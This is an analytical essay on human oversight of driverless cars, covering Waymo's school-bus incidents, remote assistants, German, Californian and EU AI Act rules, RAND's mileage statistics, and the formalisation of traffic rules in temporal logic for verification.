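A prompt answer can also be wrong. US traffic law generally forbids passing a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began to examine Waymo's compliance after a media report that one of its cars had driven around such a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, covers an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, and Waymo issued a recall in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says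 Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

The problem continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at a school bus that was loading pupils. The NTSB found that the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

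In this case, the car acted correctly until human advice led it to make a mistake. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had left her with an outdated picture. Neither seems a good explanation, because she was working in Michigan, where Waymo has one of its US centres, and the bus was standing still with its arms extended. It is still unknown why she answered as she did. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

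The case also shows a limit to the operators' assurance that a vehicle will refuse bad advice. If a remote assistant suggests a path and a cyclist appears in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car sends a question about a fact, its software presumably lacks a confident answer, so it has little to check the reply against. Engineers could set a rule in advance that no answer may release the car while it detects an extended stop arm, though this would help only when the perception software recognises the arm.

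An error rate can't be estimated from one wrong answer, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how many of its assistants' answers are wrong. The January case also doesn't show that remote staff had any part in the other passings, which may have been entirely the ADS's fault. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a later case in Austin on 25 March.

### Where remote staff are useful

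Remote staff are most useful when a situation is rare, slow and ambiguous. The vehicle can stop safely while it waits, and the person can understand things the software can't, such as what a police officer's gesture means or why a road is closed. This work can change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 per cent after the company improved the software's ability to change lanes and steer around things. The total number of requests may not have fallen, since these figures are only shares, but the change is consistent with engineers automating the common requests and leaving the unusual ones to people.

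Remote staff are also useful after something goes wrong. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica had already braked when it hit a pupil on foot, and no remote worker could have affected the impact. According to the NTSB, an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The pupil reported minor injuries.

### What the law requires of them

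Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a vehicle that drives without a driver in an approved operating area to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and release manoeuvres from a distance. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge them. She decides whether to release one, but the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if she has released it. The vehicle must also stop safely by itself if the connection fails.

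In Germany, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but she must respond to its signals and contact the passengers if it has come to a stop. American operators describe a similar arrangement, but German law makes these tasks the duty of a named role. The vehicle must also be safe before the supervisor starts deciding what to do. The German scheme wouldn't rule out a mistake like the one in Austin, since a supervisor can also misread a scene.

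Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators of driverless vehicles to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. One dispatcher had previously waited 53 minutes. When officials send an electronic notice closing an area, the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the new regulations also set qualification, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants.

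Another law, Senate Bill 1246, will apply from July 2028. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Operators must send local technicians to vehicles that block traffic, and cities can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. In this summary, the location rule covers remote drivers but not assistants, so it may not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Operators must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Network capacity doesn't add staff, however, and in December 2025 there seem to have been too few people to answer the cars.

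Industry guidance deals more directly with remote staff. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) published recommendations on training and assessing remote assistants, retraining those who make mistakes, designing their screens and supporting their well-being. Fatigue is a concern, since Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. The guidance is voluntary, and better training would do more to prevent wrong answers than to shorten the queue of requests.

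In his forthcoming essay "Backroom Drivers", Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues for going further (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*). He considers remote staff critical to safety whether they steer a vehicle or only advise it. The risks he lists include a broken connection, a surge in requests, a tired assistant and one who misunderstands the scene. A surge has already happened in San Francisco, and a misunderstanding in Austin. Wansley wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks before they cause harm, while leaving operators some freedom in how they manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing (closing an area to automated vehicles at short notice).

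A good argument for that freedom is that a law fixing the number of vehicles per assistant would be too strict for a fleet that rarely needs help, too lax for one that often does, and out of date with the next software release. A regulator could instead use simulations to test the outcome, for example by requiring an operator to show how long its cars would wait if a third of a city's traffic lights failed at five in the afternoon. The operator would have to disclose how often its vehicles send requests, a figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

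## Why check the decision logic before approval, and does that count as human oversight?

Waymo's remote assistants see only what its cars ask about, so nearly all of a driverless vehicle's decisions go by without anyone looking at them. One response is to examine the decision logic itself while there is still time to study it, and to refuse approval if it falls short. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

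1. People cannot review each driving decision while the vehicle drives. (Hardly anyone disputes this.)
2. Those decisions follow from logic that the manufacturer fixes before use. (Some dispute this, because software changes.)
3. People can state what that logic must do and check that it does so. (Many engineers dispute this.)
4. Human judgement about driving decisions therefore belongs at the stage where people state and check the requirements. (Some dispute this even if they accept the rest.)

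Trained safety drivers do stop bad manoeuvres, so the first premise is not by itself a reason to give up on intervention.

A planner with no built-in randomness responds to the same inputs in the same way until the manufacturer changes its software. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that a substantial change to an AI component may mean testing the vehicle again. A manufacturer that releases software every month might therefore need a check every month.

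Most of the disagreement is about whether people can state and check the requirements. Traffic law often requires drivers to keep a safe distance without giving a number, so someone has to choose one before a computer can check the rule. If the planner is a neural network trained on examples of driving, engineers can't look up the line of code that makes it give way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights at once.

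The conclusion also follows only if we add the premise that people should exercise judgement where they can do it well. A critic could reply that they should exercise it wherever they can still prevent harm, even if they often fail. And if the argument succeeds, it shows only that checking beforehand deserves a large share of the effort, not that watching the vehicle is pointless.

One argument for checking the decision logic before approval is that people already make important driving decisions in advance, whether or not outsiders examine them. Fernández Llorca and Gómez give the example of a pedestrian detector. If engineers make it more sensitive, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often without cause, which can lead to rear-end collisions. They treat this choice as a policy decision as well as a technical one. Uber's engineers made a similar choice when they had their system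 hold back planned braking for a second. The operator in Tempe could do nothing about that choice on the night of the crash, but an outside examiner could have challenged it months earlier.

### Who makes this argument?

Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe Levels 4 and 5 as "human-out-of-the-loop", consider it impractical to establish safety by driving test miles, and say new assessment methods are needed. They also quote the preamble of the EU's 2019 regulation on vehicle safety, which calls for common rules on "verifiable safety assurance for decision-making by automated vehicles". But in their section on human oversight, they discuss takeover requests, driver monitoring and training, and don't count checking the decision logic before approval as oversight. In a draft approval file for automated urban shuttles, the European Commission (2021) went a little further towards inspecting the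 logic by asking how manufacturers determine it.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which sells driving systems, made the most complete case for checking the decision logic before approval. Their paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving. Testing a car against that target on the road would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and each new software version would need the whole test again. They doubted that simulation could replace those miles, because someone would first have to show that the simulated road users behave like real ones. They proposed instead to define careful driving in formulas, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and to prove that the planner obeys them. Mobileye has a commercial interest in a standard that suits its products, but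 the objection to relying on test miles doesn't depend on RSS, and others had reached it independently.

### How many miles would be enough?

The best-known version of that objection is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. They started from the rate at which people died on US roads in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose an automated car is exactly as dangerous as that. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability that it drives n miles without one is

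P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−λn)

A car this dangerous could complete a short test without a death by luck. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower than λ, the test must be long enough for such luck to have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

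This is also the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same level of confidence requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count of rare events shrinks with the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, and no authority could ethically run a pre-approval test that required so many deaths.

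The calculation assumes the car stays the same, although its software will probably change many times over 275 million miles. A regulator can count miles driven on earlier versions only by assuming that the changes made nothing worse, and that assumption needs evidence other than the miles themselves.

Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once in a million miles, a car that avoids it for 3 million miles has passed the equivalent test. Developers therefore learn a lot from minor crashes and injuries long before they can draw any conclusions about deaths. But to predict deaths from minor crashes, they have to assume that deaths fall when minor crashes do.

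### The driverless record in 2026

Kalra and Paddock had test fleets in mind, and commercial fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's published data covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025, and in February 2026 the company put its total at nearly 200 million. If both figures count the same kind of miles, the fleet was adding about 17 million a month and, at that pace, would have passed 275 million in the middle of 2026.

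Even so, Waymo hasn't passed the simplest form of RAND's test. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Neither death seems to have been the software's fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison must include these two. With two deaths, the test requires 578 million miles. That is somewhat harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash, whereas a fleet's tally includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

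The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that over those 127 million miles its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its researchers had earlier published a similar comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. These estimates come from the company and depend on how it constructs the human benchmark, but small errors in the benchmark could not explain such a large difference.

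This record supports a serious objection to putting the decision logic first. People who might be hit by a car care about whether it hits them, and a proof about its planner makes no difference to them. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a regulator that kept its cars off the road until their logic was verified would have allowed many avoidable injuries. Fernández Llorca and Gómez make a related point about setting too high a standard, citing research by Kalra and Groves which suggests that cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands of lives.

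However, Waymo could compile most of this record only because regulators had already let its cars carry passengers without a driver. The next company to apply will have no such record, so the authority must decide on some other basis. The record also measures Waymo's whole operation, including its remote assistants, its maps and its choice of streets, so it is weak evidence of how the same planner would perform elsewhere.

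An average can hide a specific fault, too. During the period in which the company reported these injury figures, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times. Those events don't appear in a count of serious injuries unless a car hits a child. A check of the planner against a rule about extended stop arms might have exposed the fault. Outcomes are better evidence for deciding whether a service with a long record should continue. Checking the logic is more useful for a new company, a new software version or a rare situation, because the authority has few outcomes to examine.

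### What Article 14 asks for

Whether checking the logic counts as human oversight is a separate question. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". By that wording, an engineer who examined a car's planner a year before the car went on sale has not overseen the car.

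A later paragraph of Article 14 lets the provider (the company that develops the system) satisfy the requirement through measures built in before sale, where technically feasible. This seems more favourable to checking beforehand, but the measures must enable people to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. A stop button qualifies because someone can press it while the car is driving. A proof that the planner always gives way at crossings does not give anyone a way to intervene, though it would help with the Act's separate requirements on risk management and robustness. Under Article 14, oversight matters particularly for risks that persist despite those other requirements, so the Act treats checking beforehand and oversight as separate layers.

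It is also hard to tell whether a system complies with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained, but a system can pass even if its overseers never press the button in time. Researchers can instead give overseers a stream of outputs that contains errors and count how many they catch. This tests whether oversight works, but it is expensive, and the result may not hold in another setting. Formal verification has an advantage here, because checking a system against a formal behavioural rule gives a definite pass or fail, whereas there is no agreed number of errors that an "effective" overseer must catch.

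Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the Article into a list of checks. One is that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. A Waymo taxi would presumably fail this check, since its remote staff can't drive it. But it could pass two others, which require the company to document who governs the system and to keep tamper-evident logs. So whether a driverless car is under human oversight can depend on which checks the assessor considers essential.

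De Lemos Campos, in *The illusion of human supervision*, argues that the whole approach fails for automated vehicles. She reads "effectively overseen" as constant supervision, which decades of research on complacency suggest people can't provide, and concludes that the law sets operators up to fail. Her account of the psychology agrees with the evidence from Tempe and from Zhang and colleagues' field more widely, but her reading of the law is stricter than its text. Article 14 says that oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for something other than continuous watching by a person. Her criticism also assumes that Article 14 binds these vehicles' makers, but it does not do so directly for most cars.

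### Does Article 14 apply to cars?

Annex I of the AI Act lists existing EU product laws in two sections, and the laws on vehicle type approval are in Section B. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from most of the Act. In the Act's original version, as reproduced by the online collection ETO AGORA, only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112 applied to these systems, along with Article 57, on supervised test environments, in some circumstances. Article 14, on human oversight, therefore did not apply to them.

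It can still affect cars indirectly. Article 109 amends the 2019 vehicle safety regulation, under which the European Commission adopts detailed technical rules for automated vehicles. When those rules concern AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*). Article 107 uses the same wording for the general regulation on vehicle approval (SpringLex's online copy of the Act).

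These clauses bind the Commission and affect carmakers only through the rules it then writes. The wording is loose enough that the Commission could arguably comply by considering Article 14 and deciding that a car with no driver's seat needs a different safeguard. The Act's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* reproduces beside the Articles, explains that the clauses are limited because legislators wanted each sector's rules to reflect the Act without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

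In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). The Omnibus also changed the EU's aviation and machinery regulations, but not the two on vehicles. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that under Article 2(2), Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 now apply to Section B products, and Articles 57 to 59 apply conditionally, but Article 14 is still not on the list.

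The Omnibus put machinery in the same position as cars by moving it from Section A to Section B, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* notes. It also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI built into products until 2 August 2028, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that this date applies to Section A. So there is no date on which Article 14 will start to bind type-approved cars directly. Vehicle law determines whether their makers must provide for human oversight, and of what kind.

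### Control without a brake pedal

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control, neither of which requires anyone to be able to stop the car. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that they may be morally responsible for what it does.

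The cyclist in the earlier example needs room to get round a parked van, which is a reason for the car to hold back. The car tracks this reason if it holds back when she needs the room and drives on when she doesn't. Engineers can write the reason as a formal behavioural rule and verify that the planner follows it whenever the world model includes a cyclist in that position. Successful verification would be good evidence of tracking, within the limits of what the car perceives. Having a person in the driver's seat with a working brake pedal does not improve the tracking if that person is watching television.

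Tracing is harder to demonstrate. Simeon Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2019) devised a method that scores, in sequence, whether someone exercises operational control, how far a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility. The final score can't exceed the lowest of these. They applied the method to a car that either a person or the software could drive. It scored 5 out of 5 for control and 4 for involvement but only 2 for each kind of understanding, so its overall score was 2. An engineer who has spent months verifying the planner should score higher on understanding the system, but she may not score higher on understanding her responsibility if her employer treats her work as a formality.

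Newer work in this tradition focuses on practice. SINTEF's white paper *Automated Vehicles* offers the framework to manufacturers, road authorities and regulators as a way to cooperate on design and regulation. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, treats meaningful human control as a principle that guides design rather than a state a finished vehicle attains. That seems right, because the software in these vehicles keeps changing.

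Ex-ante verification fits the theory better than it fits Article 14, but the theory requires the car to respond to relevant reasons without settling whose reasons are relevant. Uber's system in Tempe responded very well to one of its engineers' reasons, avoiding violent braking at false alarms. Someone must decide that the pedestrian's safety outweighs a smooth ride before the theory can be used to condemn that design. Writing formal rules makes people state such decisions where others can dispute them, but a car can obey every rule and still ignore a reason that nobody thought to include.

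### Institutions and the power to intervene

If the individual overseer is the weak point, another option is to make institutions responsible. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they rely on abilities people mostly lack. He also thinks they do harm because the presence of a human makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to a front-line worker. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that any human oversight they rely on works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

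Green is writing about welfare, policing and the courts, so the proposal needs some adapting. A vehicle authority could demand evidence that a company's remote assistants catch the errors it says they catch and that its planner meets the stated rules. Many people have views on how much room a car should leave a cyclist, though probably not on how engineers verify a planner. Formal rules would give them something definite to comment on.

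The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also takes a broad view of human oversight, in which people can exercise judgement during design, real-time monitoring or later audits. It discusses automated decisions in general and warns against assuming that adding a person makes a system safe.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer more narrowly, as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. An examiner who approves a planner and has no further role does none of this while the cars are driving. Baum and Laux expect their anticipatory form of oversight, in which people set limits in advance, to remain workable where a system acts too fast for anyone to react, but it counts as human oversight only if it meets the same definition.

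Being able to change what a car does isn't enough for human oversight either. Fernández Llorca and Gómez suggest that a pedestrian who steps into the road is "on the loop" of a driverless car because she makes it brake. She may even do this on purpose. But she has no duty to supervise the car and knows nothing about its faults, so it would be odd to call her an overseer.

Ex-ante verification is therefore better described as a form of human control than as oversight in its own right. It becomes part of oversight when the people who set the requirements keep receiving evidence from the road and can tighten the rules or take the cars out of service. Baum and Laux's account allows for this because it describes oversight in layers, with some people watching individual decisions and others reviewing how the system behaves over time.

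A regulator can have a lot of power in that second role, but acts slowly. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car, which dragged the pedestrian. The driverless car was run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. Twenty-two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which covered all its driverless cars in the state.

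## How is a traffic rule turned into something a computer can check?

UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. A manufacturer that checks its planner in thousands of simulated situations can't ask a lawyer to judge each one, so it needs a version of the rules that a computer can apply. But legislators wrote the rules for human drivers and relied on their common sense to fill the gaps.

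### From statute to formula

One example is the rule about keeping a safe distance. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their own rules, requires a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. In *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi (2019) asks how large that distance is. The German Road Traffic Regulation doesn't give a number either, and it adds that the rule holds "generally", which allows exceptions.

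In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this rule and several others for German motorways into formulas. They first collected information about each rule from the statute, the Convention, court decisions and lawyers, then combined it into a plain sentence that a lawyer could review. For safe distance, the sentence requires the car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in too close, the car has a set time from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance.

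The grace period is a sensible addition, because without it any driver could put the automated car in breach by cutting in. But it comes from interpretation, not from the sentence in the statute.

Next come the predicates, which are statements about the scene that are either true or false at any given moment. This rule needs four (with names shortened here):

- *same_lane*: the automated car and the other car both occupy at least part of the same lane.
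- *in_front*: the other car's rear bumper is ahead of the automated car's front bumper.
- *cut_in*: the other car is in more than one lane at once, one of them the automated car's, and is heading further into it.
- *safe_distance*: the gap is larger than a minimum calculated from both cars' speeds and braking power and the automated car's reaction time.

The last step is to join the predicates in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used linear temporal logic, which in its basic form can express the order of events but has no clock. It can require a car to restore its distance eventually after a cut-in, but a car that took an hour would comply. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore used metric temporal logic, which adds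 time limits. With their grace period of three seconds, the rule becomes:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⟹ safe_distance )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G( … ) | "Globally": what is in the brackets holds at every moment of the drive |
| O[0, 3 s]( … ) | "Once": it held at some moment in the last three seconds, counting the present |
| P( … ) | "Previously": it held at the moment just before this one |
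| ¬ | Not |
| ∧ | And |
| ⟹ | If everything on the left is true, the right must be true too |

The part cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) is true at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but was not doing so a moment ago. The whole formula requires the distance to the other car to be safe whenever that car is ahead in the same lane and has not begun to cut in within the last three seconds.

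### A seven-second drive

Suppose a car overtakes an automated car on a motorway and moves in just ahead of it. The automated car records the scene once a second. For simplicity, assume the safe distance stays at 30 metres.

| Second | Same lane and in front? | Cutting in? | Cut-in began | Gap (metres) | Condition in the brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | – | 14 | Met, because the other car is still in the next lane |
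| 1 | Yes | Yes | Now | 15 | Met, grace period |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 s ago | 18 | Met, grace period |
| 3 | Yes | No | 2 s ago | 22 | Met, grace period |
| 4 | Yes | No | 3 s ago | 26 | Met, grace period |
| 5 | Yes | No | 4 s ago | 28 | Broken |
| 6 | Yes | No | 5 s ago | 31 | Met |

The gap is too short from second 1 to second 5, but only second 5 counts as a violation. Because G covers every moment, that one violation makes the whole drive fail. The automated car could have passed by slowing a little more, so that the gap exceeded 30 metres by second 5. The same drive would also have passed if the engineers had set the grace period to four seconds.

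Writing the rule as a formula also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in the plain sentence. The formula imposes no requirement during the grace period, so a car that accelerated towards the car cutting in would still comply with this rule. If the other car straddles the line, straightens up and then turns in again, this counts as a second cut-in and the three seconds restart, which a lawyer might or might not accept.

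### What can engineers do with the formula?

The simplest use is to monitor recorded drives, as in the table. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorway traffic, each followed for several seconds. About 63 per cent kept a safe distance throughout, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits, and 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. The formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, much faster than people manage, so more drivers would have failed with a realistic figure. Either more than a third of drivers break the distance rule within a few seconds of filming, or the formula is stricter than the law as courts and police apply it. I suspect both are partly true, but we can't tell from the recordings how much each explains.

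A pass from a monitor applies only to the drive it checked, and is reliable only if the record of that drive is accurate. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) ran checks on video of a human driver who began to overtake where a dip and a bend hid an oncoming car. About six seconds in, the car appeared and the checks switched from pass to fail. They then switched back to pass for a few frames, although the danger remained. The software had briefly mismeasured the oncoming car's position, in light rain and with the car only a few pixels wide.

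Engineers can also use the formula to search for violations in simulation, which they call falsification. Each simulated drive gets a numerical score rather than a pass or fail, such as the smallest margin by which the car kept the rule. The seven-second drive scores minus 2 metres, because at second 5 the gap was 28 metres and should have exceeded 30. A search program varies the speeds and the timing of the cut-in, keeps the changes that lower the score, and repeats. Finding a violation proves that the planner can break the rule, at least in that simulator. If the program finds none after a million attempts, there may still be one among the cases it didn't try.

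Model checking software explores every state that a mathematical model of the planner and its surroundings can reach, and either confirms that the rule always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. The model has to be simple enough to explore, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the rule. Rizaldi mentions an earlier verification of a vehicle controller that assumed 5 metres was a safe distance. Even if that verification was flawless, the cars could still collide, because nobody had shown that 5 metres was enough.

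In theorem proving, a person writes a mathematical proof and a program checks every step. A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, such as every possible combination of speeds, if its assumptions hold. It takes a lot of expert labour, and it is easy to misread what someone has proved. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues applied the theorem prover Isabelle to the German rules for overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They proved that their distance checker accepts a gap exactly when two cars braking as assumed would not collide. Isabelle then generated the monitoring code from the proven definitions. The proof shows that the checker will detect a car that doesn't keep its distance, but not that any car will keep it. The 2017 example ignored rounding errors, which Rizaldi's later thesis dealt with.

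### Who decides what "sufficiently clear" means?

Rizaldi and colleagues tested their monitor on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, and the car broke one rule. German law requires an overtaking driver to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". They had translated this to mean that the car starts to merge if and only if the gap behind it is large enough. Under that translation, a car that waits even a moment after the gap opens breaks the rule. When they weakened the rule so that the car may merge only if the gap is large enough but need not do so at once, the same manoeuvre passed. But the weaker rule would also pass a car that never moved back. The legal requirement lies somewhere between the two versions, so someone has to decide how many seconds a car may wait before merging.

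Rule 162 of the British Highway Code poses the same problem. It tells drivers to make sure before overtaking that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead". Harper and colleagues turned this into a distance by dividing overtaking into pulling out, passing and cutting back in, and calculating how far away an oncoming car must be for all three to finish safely. That distance depends on how sharply the overtaking car turns and how close it passes, so they defined a relaxed, a nominal and an aggressive style. They then simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle at 25 mph, with an oncoming car travelling at the same speed.

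| Simulated run | Distance to the oncoming car at the start | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 metres | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss (within 1 metre) | 58 metres | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Head-on collision | 36 metres | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car drove the same path in every run, roughly in the nominal style. The road was sufficiently clear under the aggressive standard, which requires only 40 metres, in a run where the two cars came within a metre of each other. It was not sufficiently clear under the relaxed standard even in the run that went well. The aggressive standard has some basis, because a car that did overtake aggressively could have got past in 58 metres, though it might have broken other rules. But an outside tester may not know which style the planner is meant to use. She will report violations where there was no danger if she assumes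 the most cautious style, and she will overlook near-collisions if she assumes the boldest.

The motorway formulas contain many similar choices. In some kinds of slow traffic, German law lets a car pass vehicles on its left at a slightly higher speed, and Maierhofer and colleagues set "slightly" at less than 20 km/h. They count braking as abrupt if it exceeds 2 metres per second squared, and a car as being in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 10 km/h or less. These values seem reasonable. They are listed with the three-second grace period in a table of "user-defined parameters", but in the sentence written for lawyers the grace period is only a "predefined time". A lawyer could approve that sentence without considering whether three seconds is right, even though the lawfulness of the seven-second drive depends on it.

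If an authority uses such a formula to approve vehicles, the engineer's number serves as an interpretation of the law for every vehicle in the fleet. No court has endorsed that interpretation, and a court may later disagree with it. Human drivers also interpret the law whenever they judge a gap, but each does so separately, and nobody can inspect the threshold they use. The formula has the advantage that a regulator can read the three-second threshold, ask for two seconds instead, and recheck every recorded drive the same afternoon.

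### How much of the law resists translation?

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company to review the German rules that matter for motorway driving. Their study appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They found more than 160 rules and formalised 111, and most of the others were definitions that the formal vocabulary already covered. The 111 rules needed over 600 terms, of which fewer than 60 could not be fully defined, about half of them because the legal concept itself is vague. But these terms appear in so many rules that only 62 per cent of the 111 were complete.

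For the unfinished rules, they wrote two versions, a strict one to identify drives that definitely comply and a lenient one to identify drives that definitely don't. For example, the distance rule includes the word "generally", which allows for exceptions. Vehicles in a convoy are an accepted exception, and cars just moving off after a queue may be another. The strict version therefore excuses only convoys, while the lenient one also excuses anyone driving at 10 metres per second or less. A car that follows too closely at 8 metres per second, outside a convoy, fails the strict version but passes the lenient one, so the computer leaves the case undecided and a lawyer can look at it. This seems to me the most honest treatment of vagueness in this literature, although it gives up the definite pass or fail that makes formal rules attractive to auditors.

 

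Westhofen and colleagues want the system to classify a situation as lawful only when a legal expert would, but they doubt that the system and the expert can ever agree completely. Even plain words can mean different things to engineers and lawyers. An engineer might train the perception software to recognise vehicles from pictures of things with wheels on a road, while the lawyer who defined "vehicle" meant to include trams and trains. The car would then follow a tram too closely, even though the formula for the rule was correct.

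One way to test for such mismatches is to compare the computer's answers with those of experts. Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues formalised the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a logic built for obligations and permissions with exceptions. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), they simulated overtaking scenarios and had domain experts interpret them, to check whether the system was right about when it was safe to overtake. This can reveal a bad threshold, but only in the scenarios someone thought to include, and city driving will need many more scenarios. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the German work to junctions, and had to treat junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither as separate cases.

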